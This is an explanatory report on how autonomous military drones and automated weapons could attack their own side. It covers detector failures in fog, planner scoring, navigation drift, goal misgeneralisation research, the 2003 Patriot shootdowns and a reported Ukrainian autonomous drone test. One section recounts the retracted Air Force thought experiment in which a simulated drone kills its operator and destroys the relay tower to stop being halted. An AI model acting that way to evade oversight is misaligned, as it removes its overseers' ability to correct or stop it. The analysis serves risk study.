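Tests on real military vehicles are rarer. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on a private European collection of 3,316 video frames. The footage includes T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured vehicles and civilian cars, with real snow at a site in Norway and some real rain at a site in France. The best detector reached an average precision of just under 30 percent. The task was easier than choosing a target, because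 the researchers merged everything from cars to tanks into a single "vehicle" label.

These results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the weather. All the drone footage came from France, and all the footage from Norway was filmed at ground level, so weather and viewpoint changed together. The models had also trained mostly on civilian pictures. The researchers conclude that training on military images is still crucial.

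### What training on bad-weather pictures recovers

The usual remedy is to add bad-weather pictures to the training data, which can help a great deal. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used drone pictures of civilian vehicles to which *HazyDet* had added haze. A detector trained only on clear pictures had an mAP of 34.6 out of 100 on the hazy ones.

The researchers then adapted the detector without human labels for the hazy pictures. One copy, the "teacher", labelled the pictures, and another, the "student", trained on the teacher's highest-confidence labels. The score rose to 66.9. Both scores are for hazy pictures, so the difference shows how much the adaptation helped, not how much the haze had lowered the score.

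Even after the gain, trucks remained much harder to detect than cars. The score for cars rose from 49 to 78, and the score for trucks from 14 to 45. Cars outnumber trucks by about 21 to 1 in the *HazyDet* training pictures, which probably contributes to the gap. A similar problem could affect any rare military vehicle, because developers would have few pictures of it in any weather and fewer still in fog.

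Extra training also helped in the fog experiment by Levy Birkental and colleagues, where a detector trained on both clear and foggy pictures gained up to 32 points of mAP in fog. But it lost 9.1 percent of its accuracy in clear air, and it still failed in the thickest fog, where the pictures contained too little information.

Training on artificial darkness worked less well in *AegisBench*, which retrained the three detectors on pictures with the two milder levels of low light and tested them on the darkest level. The share of people found rose from zero to 12 percent for Faster R-CNN, 6 percent for RT-DETR and 19 percent for YOLOv11. But the retraining barely helped YOLOv11 on real night pictures, where it found 4 of 759 people, compared with 2 before.

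Retraining for one condition can also make a detector worse in others. After the low-light training, the share of people that RT-DETR found across 24 other degraded conditions, such as smoke and glare, fell by about 4 percentage points on average, although Faster R-CNN's share rose by about 4 points. Developers would therefore have to repeat all their earlier tests after each retraining.

Pictures taken in real bad weather are scarce. *HazyDet* contains 11,000 pictures with artificial haze and only 600 taken in real fog. Feng and colleagues warn that training on artificial haze may not carry over to real haze, and that a model trained only on a few real pictures tends to fit them too closely to work well on others. They trained their detector on the artificial pictures, then adjusted part of it using the real ones. It beat its closest competitor by 1.5 points of mAP on real haze.

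*Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) does not measure how a change in weather affects a detector, although its results appear to show that weather hardly matters. The study used 1,700 drone pictures of tanks, artillery, soldiers and other military targets. It trained a separate detector on each of four altered versions of the pictures, then tested each detector in the same condition it had trained on. The detector for light artificial fog and blur had an mAP of 0.694 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the one for plain greyscale pictures had 0.603.

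Even the ranking of the four conditions is doubtful. The study's imitation thermal pictures were greyscale pictures with false colours added. False colours can't add information, yet these pictures scored 0.680. Evidently, a difference of about 8 points can arise from something other than what the pictures contain.

### Ten enemy vehicles and ninety friendly ones

The risk of friendly fire depends partly on how many friendly vehicles are nearby, so detection scores alone don't measure it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an area contains 10 enemy vehicles and 90 friendly ones, and a system flags those it classifies as enemy.

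In clear air, the system flags 90 percent of the 10 enemy vehicles and 1 percent of the 90 friendly ones. On average, that is 9 enemy vehicles and 0.9 friendly ones, so 9 percent of the flagged vehicles are friendly (0.9/9.9). In fog, it flags 60 percent of the enemy vehicles and 5 percent of the friendly ones. That is an average of 6 enemy vehicles and 4.5 friendly ones, so 43 percent of the flagged vehicles are friendly (4.5/10.5).

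| Condition | Enemy vehicles flagged | Friendly vehicles flagged | Friendly share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 9 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Fog | 6 | 4.5 | 43% |
| If fog only caused more misses | 6 | 0.9 | 13% |
| If fog only caused more false flags | 9 | 4.5 | 33% |

Most of this change does not show up in the system's overall accuracy. The system classifies 98.1 percent of all the vehicles correctly in clear air and 91.5 percent in fog, a drop of less than 7 points, while the friendly share of flagged vehicles rises almost fivefold.

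Most of the increase comes from the false flags, as the last two rows of the table show. To bring the friendly share back down to 9 percent in fog while still flagging 6 enemy vehicles, the system could flag no more than 0.67 percent of the friendly ones, a lower rate than in clear air.

The mix of vehicles matters as much as the error rates. With 50 vehicles on each side and the same fog, only about 8 percent of the flagged vehicles would be friendly. Bad weather can also change the mix, because a drone that drifts off course may end up over its own side's lines, where most of the vehicles are friendly. Hodge and colleagues call this a label shift, in which the share of each type of vehicle, p(*y*), changes but each type looks the same as before. A rainstorm could therefore raise the error rates by degrading the camera's images, and bring more friendly vehicles into view by disrupting the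 drone's navigation.

### New uniforms and vehicles

Changes during a war can also make a detector misjudge targets in perfect weather. The change of uniforms that Colijn and Podar mention can be what Hodge and colleagues call a concept shift, in which the pictures stay the same but their correct labels change. If an army captures enemy tanks and starts using them, the tanks look the same in pictures, but the correct label is now "friendly". A better camera would not help. Retraining would help only if the tanks carried a visible distinguishing mark, which mud or snow could cover.

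An object's appearance can also change while its correct label stays the same. For example, a detector's training images may not include tanks with cages welded on to protect them from drones. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. They point out that cleaning up the image or switching to a backup sensor can't solve this, because the picture is already accurate. In snow, soldiers may put on white oversuits, so the weather and the clothing can change on the same day.

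An entirely new vehicle may not fit any of the detector's labels, in which case the detector can only miss it or mislabel it. Developers can add a label once someone has noticed the vehicle and they have enough pictures of it, but every drone in the field uses the old model until the update arrives.

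## How could a drone re-plan its way into attacking its own side?

A wrong label leads to friendly fire only if another part of the drone's software acts on it, for example by re-planning in flight.

A drone could re-plan its way into attacking friendly forces in at least four ways. Its position estimate can drift until it is searching over friendly troops. It can lose its target and lock on to a similar friendly vehicle. A learned policy (software that has learned by trial and error which actions to take) can pursue the wrong goal in new conditions. An update can also change the drone's behaviour after testing. Only the wrong-goal failure requires a learned policy. The other three can happen in a drone that combines a learned detector with simple hand-written rules.

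### A planner that switches targets in fog

Consider an invented planner that scores every vehicle the drone detects and attacks the one with the highest score:

score = 10 × P(enemy) − travel cost

P(enemy) is the software's estimated probability that the vehicle is an enemy, and the travel cost stands for the battery charge needed to reach it. Vehicle A is an enemy tank. Vehicle B is friendly and a little further away.

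| Condition | A (enemy) | B (friendly) | Planner attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8 | 10 × 0.2 − 2 = 0 | A |
| Fog | 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 | 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3 | B |

Fog hides most of A's detail, so A's probability falls. The software also misreads B and raises its probability to 0.5. B now leads by one point, so the drone turns towards it, even though neither the formula nor the detector has changed.

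The same switch could happen without any misreading. If A moves out of range, the only vehicle left is B, which has a score of 0. A planner that must attack something will attack B, even though its estimated chance that B is an enemy is only 20 percent.

An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty of 50 × P(friend) from each score, but this protects B only if the planner can also choose not to attack, an option worth 0 points. If every vehicle is either an enemy or a friend, the two probabilities add up to 1. In fog, B then scores 3 − 50 × 0.5 = −22 and A scores 2 − 50 × 0.7 = −33, so a planner that has to attack one of them would still choose B.

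Even then, the penalty fails if the software wrongly gives a friend a high probability of being an enemy. If it gives B a 0.95 probability of being an enemy and 0.05 of being a friend, B scores 9.5 − 2 − 2.5 = 5, and the drone attacks. B scores above zero whenever P(enemy) exceeds about 0.87, so the penalty acts as a confidence threshold, and its reliability depends on how well the software's probabilities are calibrated.

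Raising the penalty to 200 would save B by lowering its score to −2.5. But on a clear day A would score 9 − 1 − 200 × 0.1 = −12, so the drone would not attack a real enemy tank it had identified with 90 percent confidence. Designers have to decide how many real targets they will give up to avoid one attack on a friend.

CSIS found no ranking of this kind in systems at the front, so the example illustrates a mechanism rather than a known drone. It also doesn't explain how the drone would estimate P(enemy). The labels used by Ukraine's ZIR kit, for instance, don't show which side a vehicle belongs to. A simple system might infer the side from position and treat every tank inside the search zone as an enemy, so its planner would depend on navigation as well as vision.

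### Drifting over friendly troops

Suppose a commander draws a search zone that begins 1 km beyond the friendly front line. The drone loses satellite navigation, and a change in the wind that its software can't measure pushes it back towards its own side. An error of only 1 m/s in the wind estimate displaces the drone by 1.2 km after 20 minutes, so the area it actually searches begins 200 metres behind the front line.

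The drone finds a tank there and correctly identifies it, but the position estimate wrongly places it inside the zone, where the rule treats tanks as targets. Every other component has worked as designed. This can happen with only a list of waypoints and a rule that picks the highest-scoring vehicle.

Re-planning can make a drone more likely to attack its own side. If the drone finds no target, its software may extend the search, which gives the error in its estimated position more time to grow and brings more vehicles into view. Even if the drone's position is accurate, it can attack its own side if friendly troops move into the search zone after launch.

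*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, shows the effect of a longer search by comparing two weapons. HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew has chosen or strongly suspects is there. The Harpy, a loitering weapon that also attacks radars, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault of mistaking friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target.

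Suppose a drone has a 0.1 percent chance of meeting and accepting a wrong target in each minute of searching. Over four and a half minutes, the total risk is about 0.45 percent. Over two and a half hours, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14 percent. With drift, the risk per minute would also rise during the flight.

### Losing one target and finding another

A drone can also switch targets after a person has chosen the right one. Under last-mile autonomy, an operator selects an enemy vehicle and tracking software follows it in the drone's video. If the vehicle passes behind trees or into fog, the software loses it. Designers have good reason to let the software search again, since otherwise every brief obstruction would waste a drone.

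A simple rule would be to search near where the target disappeared and lock on to the closest match. A vehicle moving at up to 10 m/s can be up to 30 metres away after 3 seconds and up to 300 metres away after 30 seconds, which makes the search area 100 times as large. If other vehicles are spread evenly, the larger area also contains 100 times as many candidates, and friendly vehicles of the same model may match just as well as the original target.

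This can also happen without a learned planner. Once the drone locks on to a different vehicle from the one the operator intended, its software has selected the target. A crew could therefore launch a weapon that counts as semi-autonomous and cause an attack that no person chose.

Learned controllers sometimes fail in the opposite way, by carrying on as if the target were still there. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested robot policies that pick up household objects in simulation. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for where it usually stood. A drone with this fault might strike the spot where its target had been, which would be dangerous if friendly troops had since moved there.

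### Learning the wrong goal

People wrote the invented planner's goal as a formula. A learned policy instead learns its behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward for good results. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the intended one. This can happen even if the designers' reward was correct.

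Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Running to the right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, so training had not favoured the intended goal over the unintended one.

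Another of their experiments resembles the problem of the lost target. They trained a program to find a yellow line in a maze, then replaced the line with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The program went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it was matching colour rather than shape. The designers could not have predicted from the training which feature it would follow.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this fault in a program that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the program learned to follow an expert partner that always took the correct route. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong route, the program kept following, even though it could observe that it was losing points at each wrong sphere. A drone trained to follow a leader could similarly follow one whose navigation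 had failed.

Mission length can matter too. In a game from the same study, a program had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained one version on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples as a result. A version trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Drones trained on short flights could likewise meet situations late in a long mission that never came up in training.

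The same fault might lead to fratricide. Suppose that in every training scenario enemy armour drives towards the drone's own lines, while friendly armour drives away from them. The designers reward hits on enemy vehicles and penalise hits on friendly ones. A policy that attacks any armoured vehicle approaching those lines gets a perfect score. In a real snowstorm, friendly tanks retreat towards those lines, and the policy attacks them. It does this even if their markings are visible, because it never had to use markings to earn its reward.

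This differs from the planner's mistake in fog. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system can still do the intended task. If fog hides every difference between friendly and enemy tanks, the system can't do the task at all, so an attack on the wrong tank is a failure of capability. Investigators could tell the two apart by replaying the flight in a simulator with clear, correct markings. If the policy still attacks the friendly tank, its goal is probably wrong.

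*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of how the world works can reduce capability failures but can worsen goal misgeneralisation, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A repair that helped the drone fly better in snow would also help it reach the retreating tanks more reliably.

A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), explains why the fault survives training. It considers a proxy goal, meaning one that usually calls for the same behaviour as the true goal. Suppose the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training situations, and training may stop once the average score is within ε of the best possible. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose at most 1 point in each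 of those situations, or α on average. If α is no greater than ε, that policy can pass as fully trained. For example, if friendly vehicles approach their own lines in 1 percent of the scenarios, a policy that attacks them every time may lose only 0.01 on average.

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the fault by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a more systematic method, which uses a second program to find situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score and make them more common in training. In simple grid worlds this worked better than random variation, but it did not always remove the fault. It also requires a simulator that can produce the situations that reveal the fault and a reward that is correct in them, so a drone's developers would have to think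 of including something like a friendly retreat in snow.

Real robots show a related failure. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They left the objects on the table in place but changed the instruction to name a different one. One policy still picked up the original object in 74.2 percent of trials and the newly named one in 5.8 percent. For the other policy, the figures were 90.8 and 3.3 percent. In simulation, the researchers could recover the new target's name from the policies' internal signals, so the instruction had reached the software but rarely determined what it did. If a drone used a policy of this kind, an operator who noticed it heading for a friendly vehicle might not be able to redirect it by naming another target.

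These experiments, which used video games, grid worlds and table-top robot arms, show that a system can competently pursue a wrong goal even when its rewards are correct, but they don't estimate how often this would happen in a drone. The drones known to be in use in Ukraine mostly follow hand-written rules after detection, so they can't fail this way unless a learned component takes over choosing their actions.

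Learned planners have been demonstrated in tests. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a California test by Scout AI, an American start-up. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. One drone then destroyed an unarmed truck without human intervention during the attack. The company expected to need at least another year of development before deployment. The account mentions no friendly vehicles that the system had to distinguish from the target, so the test provides little evidence about the risk of fratricide.

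Researchers also train combat policies in simulators, where they have to set a penalty for friendly fire. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated aircraft earns 1 to 2 points for destroying an opponent and loses 2 for destroying a friend. A separate "commander" policy selects whether each aircraft should fight or escape, and which opponent it should attack. The commander's reward formula omits the friendly-fire penalty. The aircraft's policies have learned to avoid destroying friends, but the commander could learn to send them into crowded fights where that is harder. Each simulated aircraft also receives data on which of its neighbours are friendly, which a real drone in fog might lack.

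### When behaviour changes after testing

Updating the detector can make a drone attack a friendly vehicle it previously left alone, even if the planner hasn't changed. In the invented example with a penalty of 50, suppose the old detector gives friendly vehicle B a probability of 0.85 of being an enemy. B scores −1, so the drone doesn't attack. A new version, retrained to find more tanks in snow, gives B a probability of 0.88. B now scores 0.8, and the drone attacks. The new detector may be better on average, but the designers chose the penalty based on the old detector's probabilities.

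Shared learning could introduce such changes without a deliberate redesign. In the air-combat simulation, all aircraft of one type share a policy that learns from all their experience. Training finishes before the policy is used, but an army could collect data from its drones in the field and retrain a common model every week.

One mistake could then lead to more. Suppose a drone hits a friendly truck in fog, nobody checks the wreck, and the attack is recorded in the training data as a successful strike on an enemy. The next model gives similar trucks a higher enemy score, so more drones attack them and add more false records. Training a model on its own most confident labels carries the same risk, because confident mistakes are included as correct examples.

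A weapon that kept learning during its missions would be harder still to test. Shah and colleagues studied a program that learned continuously in a simple world where it earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As the program's skill improved, it cut down nearly everything, and it learned to leave some trees standing only after a long period with almost no reward. An early test would have missed the problem because the program was still too clumsy to do much damage.

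Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that learns to favour supply targets and gradually moves on to bridges and power plants.

Updates also spread any new fault to every drone that installs them. Scharre notes that soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same one at the same time. Suppose 100 drones fly every day and each has a 1 percent daily chance of attacking a friend. If the failures are independent, there is one attack a day on average, and the chance of ten or more on any given day is less than one in a million. If the failures all come from a shared flaw that a certain kind of weather triggers on 1 percent of days, all 100 drones fail on those days and none fail on the rest. The average is still one attack a day, but the attacks happen together, which Scharre calls "mass fratricide".

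### How one wrong report spreads through a swarm

One drone's mistake can spread to the drones it exchanges information with. *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020) describes a common rule for keeping a group of robots together, in which each robot repeatedly sets its motion to the average of its own and its neighbours'. A faulty robot's error then spreads to its neighbours, and from them to theirs.

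Suppose five drones are in contact and should have no sideways motion, but a faulty one keeps reporting a sideways speed of 10 m/s. After one update, the other four average the five speeds and move sideways at 10/5 = 2 m/s. After two updates they move at (4 × 2 + 10)/5 = 3.6 m/s, and after ten at about 8.9 m/s. The group ends up following the faulty drone, possibly out of its search zone.

Reports about targets can spread in the same way. Suppose that friends and enemies were equally common beforehand, and one drone estimates a probability of 0.8 that friendly vehicle B is an enemy. B's score is then −4, so the drone does not attack. It sends its estimate to a second drone, which sends it back. If the software treats the returned message as a fresh sighting, it multiplies the 4-to-1 odds by themselves to get 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. B's score rises to about 4.5, and the drone attacks,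 although neither drone has collected any new data on B.

Two real sightings may not be independent either, because drones looking through the same fog with the same detector are likely to make the same mistake. Research on robot swarms has often assumed that sensors are accurate or that only a few robots are faulty. *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors* (2022) describes itself as the first study of its kind of group decision in which every robot's sensor is inaccurate.

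Designers can limit how far errors spread. *Collective Anomaly Perception During Multi-Robot Patrol* (2023) warns that false information can produce a false consensus, and notes that robots in a group often exchange beliefs only one-to-one, partly to slow the spread of errors. Some systems also let a robot report "uncertain" instead of true or false. In *Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms* (2024), robots use information from their neighbours to estimate how far their own sensors have degraded. This should work less well if fog has misled the neighbours too.

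A core concern in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) is how an armed drone behaves after it loses contact with its swarm or leader. The drone may be working from an old report of where friendly troops are, and it can't receive a correction.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known story of a drone attacking its own side never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled*, he began, "We were training it in simulation".

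Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) describes Hamilton's account of a drone whose task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, but whose operator sometimes told it to stop. In his account, the drone killed the operator for getting in the way of its objective. After further training taught it not to kill the operator, it attacked the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

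On 2 June the Society added a correction to its website. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also said that the service had not run any such simulation. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but concluded that there was no evidence for the original story.

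A thought experiment can still describe a real weakness. This one requires the designers to mistakenly reward the drone for destroying missile sites but not for obeying orders, so it differs from goal misgeneralisation. The training simulation must also let the drone attack its operator and keep earning points afterwards, or trial and error would never reinforce the attack. The invented planner couldn't behave this way because it only compares the vehicles it detects and cannot predict that an attack would prevent a future order.

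None of the four routes to friendly fire requires the machine to have hostile intent. The planner in fog attacks B because B has the highest score, which is the same reason it would have attacked A. Even goal misgeneralisation, as Shah and colleagues define it, does not require a system to represent a goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it.

CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report from an American defence research organisation, similarly distinguishes the fratricide that software built for one narrow task can cause from the fundamentally different dangers people associate with a general, superintelligent AI. CNA also judges that what the media most commonly fears about military AI poses little real risk of fratricide, partly because those fears ignore the larger human process in which armed forces use weapons. This is less reassuring for a drone that has lost its radio link, because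 the people in that process can no longer intervene after launch.

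## Have automated weapons or autonomous drones attacked their own side?

Older automated weapons have attacked their own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The two shootings are far better documented than any attack by a drone that chose its own target, because several official inquiries examined them.

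### How Patriot decides to fire

Patriot's radar tracks objects, and its software classifies each track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar signals). In 2003 the software used rules that engineers had written, so neither shooting involved a learned component. Weather did not cause either shooting.

Patriot crews can use semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, or automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode makes Patriot an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

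Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, recalls an engineer at the main contractor telling him that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode were adapted from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Safeguard was designed to shoot at the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in air that friendly aircraft also use, where misclassification is much more likely. Written rules can therefore fail for much the same reason as a learned detector, if an army uses them in conditions they were not written for.

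When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in every step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootings. Hawley thinks the apparent success against Scuds made the Army complacent.

### The Tornado

In 2003 Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. Patriot had no general air-defence role. Its software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and a crew fired. Hawley notes that the rules of engagement permitted this. The crew followed a valid rule, but the classification was wrong. A drone that kept strictly to its list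 of permitted targets would make the same mistake if it misidentified a vehicle as one of them.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment is designed to catch this kind of mistake. It sends an aircraft a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's equipment returns a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply may mean an enemy aircraft, a missile, or a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed or has the wrong codes.

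The Board found that Mode IV, the IFF mode in use, "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The full report is classified, and in the public summary the Board does not discuss the two aircraft separately, so the summary does not show whether the Tornado's equipment replied. Hawley describes the crew's decision only in general terms, writing that in both shootings the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

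### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before the system fired again. They had units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. The system could then go through every step of an engagement except the launch.

Hawley's 2017 account of what followed is the most detailed. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant the units to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

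The interceptor's onboard seeker switched on near the ballistic missile's expected position. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker detected the F/A-18 nearby.

The Board's summary gives a simpler account, in which Patriot classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile. If Hawley's later version is right, the software never misclassified the F/A-18, so a better aircraft classifier would not have saved it. Better IFF might not have either, because neither a false track nor a real ballistic missile can reply to an IFF query. The last step resembles what can happen when a drone loses its target and its software locks on to the closest match.

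An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. His argument is persuasive about the launch, which the director never intended. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the director could have aborted in time, because the inquiry reports are classified.

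The Air Force then withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a fratricide rate of 18 percent for US Patriot units. Of their 11 engagements, nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F/A-18. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it.)

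So 18 percent is the share of engagements that hit a friendly aircraft, not the chance that Patriot would shoot down a given one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, so two losses amount to one in 20,500 sorties, or about 0.005 percent. The smaller figure is useful to a pilot deciding whether to fly, and the larger one to a commander deciding whether to trust a launch.

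The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, though the exact ratio is 41,000 to 9, or about 4,556 to 1. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate per flight produces a high share of friendly victims. The example of ten enemy vehicles and ninety friendly ones shows the same problem in a much milder form. To engage all nine missiles and keep the friendly share of engagements below 1 percent, Patriot could have made no more than one mistake in about 450,000 sorties.

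The Board made a similar point about exposure. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters if every flight had passed within view of every unit once. An error rate of one in a million would then have produced two or three mistaken engagements. Most flights probably came near only a few units, but one unit could observe the same aircraft many times.

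Eleven engagements are also too few to give a precise rate. If they were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent. They were not fully independent, because commanders changed the procedure after the Tornado was shot down, and the Air Force stopped almost all firing after the F/A-18 was shot down. The rate from that campaign predicts little about another one.

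The Board counted a third fratricide incident, which is not part of the 18 percent. The pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. People also attack their own side, and any fair judgement of an automated weapon has to compare its record with theirs.

### Crews who trusted the machine

The Defense Science Board named two shortfalls besides IFF. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own battalion. Patriot's software, displays and operating rules suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews in Iraq mostly encountered friendly aircraft. The Board wanted more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft and a repaired Mode IV. It still judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success.

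Hawley traces the problem back to Patriot's design. He says engineers automated as many functions as they could and left the rest to operators, with little study of what those tasks were or whether people could do them. A series of operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training and procedures did not account for it.

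After 1991 the Patriot community taught crews a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews trained largely through rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the positions that controlled firing. Hawley argues that this led to automation bias, in which people accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, had noticed "absolute trust in automation" among operators.

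Vane described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for a rare failure in a machine that usually works, so Hawley does not see lack of effort as the main problem. The longer the machine works, the less people check it, and when something odd happens they have to reconstruct the whole situation before deciding whether to step in. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the rules on human control.

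Some evidence suggests that the Patriot failures in Iraq were foreseeable. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the pitfalls of automated air defence, and he says an Army investigator later told him it had predicted everything that went wrong with Patriot in Iraq. But Hawley is reporting praise for his own paper, and the inquiries are classified, so outsiders cannot check how much excessive trust contributed compared with poor IFF.

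His explanation also fits the Tornado shooting better than the F/A-18 shooting. The crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong label. By the time the F/A-18 was shot down, commanders had already stopped trusting the system and added a safeguard, but the director misunderstood which mode his own units were in. A drone operator could make the same mistake by believing the software will wait for confirmation when it is set to attack.

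The Army later added checks before firing and used scenarios like those of 2003 to train crews to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when unscripted events put crews in situations they had not trained for.

The Patriot cases show that fratricide can happen without machine learning, but not how often a learned detector would cause it, in fog or in clear air. Patriot also had a crew, an IFF system and a way to abort a missile in flight, all of which a small attack drone without a radio link normally lacks.

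### Ten drones without a video feed

The strongest claim that drones have killed soldiers without human approval concerns a Ukrainian test in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who supplied the technology, described the test to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event, and the magazine reported it in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), a unit sent ten quadcopters to the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode".

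The Ukrainian news site Glavcom gives more detail in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* (2026). The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then searched an assigned stretch of the front and attacked whatever their software recognised. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and Kokhanovskyy reported the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

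That count is the only published measurement. Nobody recorded the attacks, so the unit inferred from the scene that its drones had caused the deaths. The test took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where other weapons were in use. Kokhanovskyy did not oversee it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the claim comes from him and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Small Wars Journal reports the weather, how many drones hit something, or what happened to the rest.

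Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the drones had no means of recognising friendly troops. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. If that is accurate, only the boundary of the search area protected Ukrainian troops, and the drones could keep within it only as accurately as they could estimate their own position. Wind drift could move a drone several hundred metres in a ten-minute flight, and opposing troops near a contested town may be closer together than that.

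Kokhanovskyy said the test was a one-off because Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He said officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule. Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose drone regiment did not take part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved.

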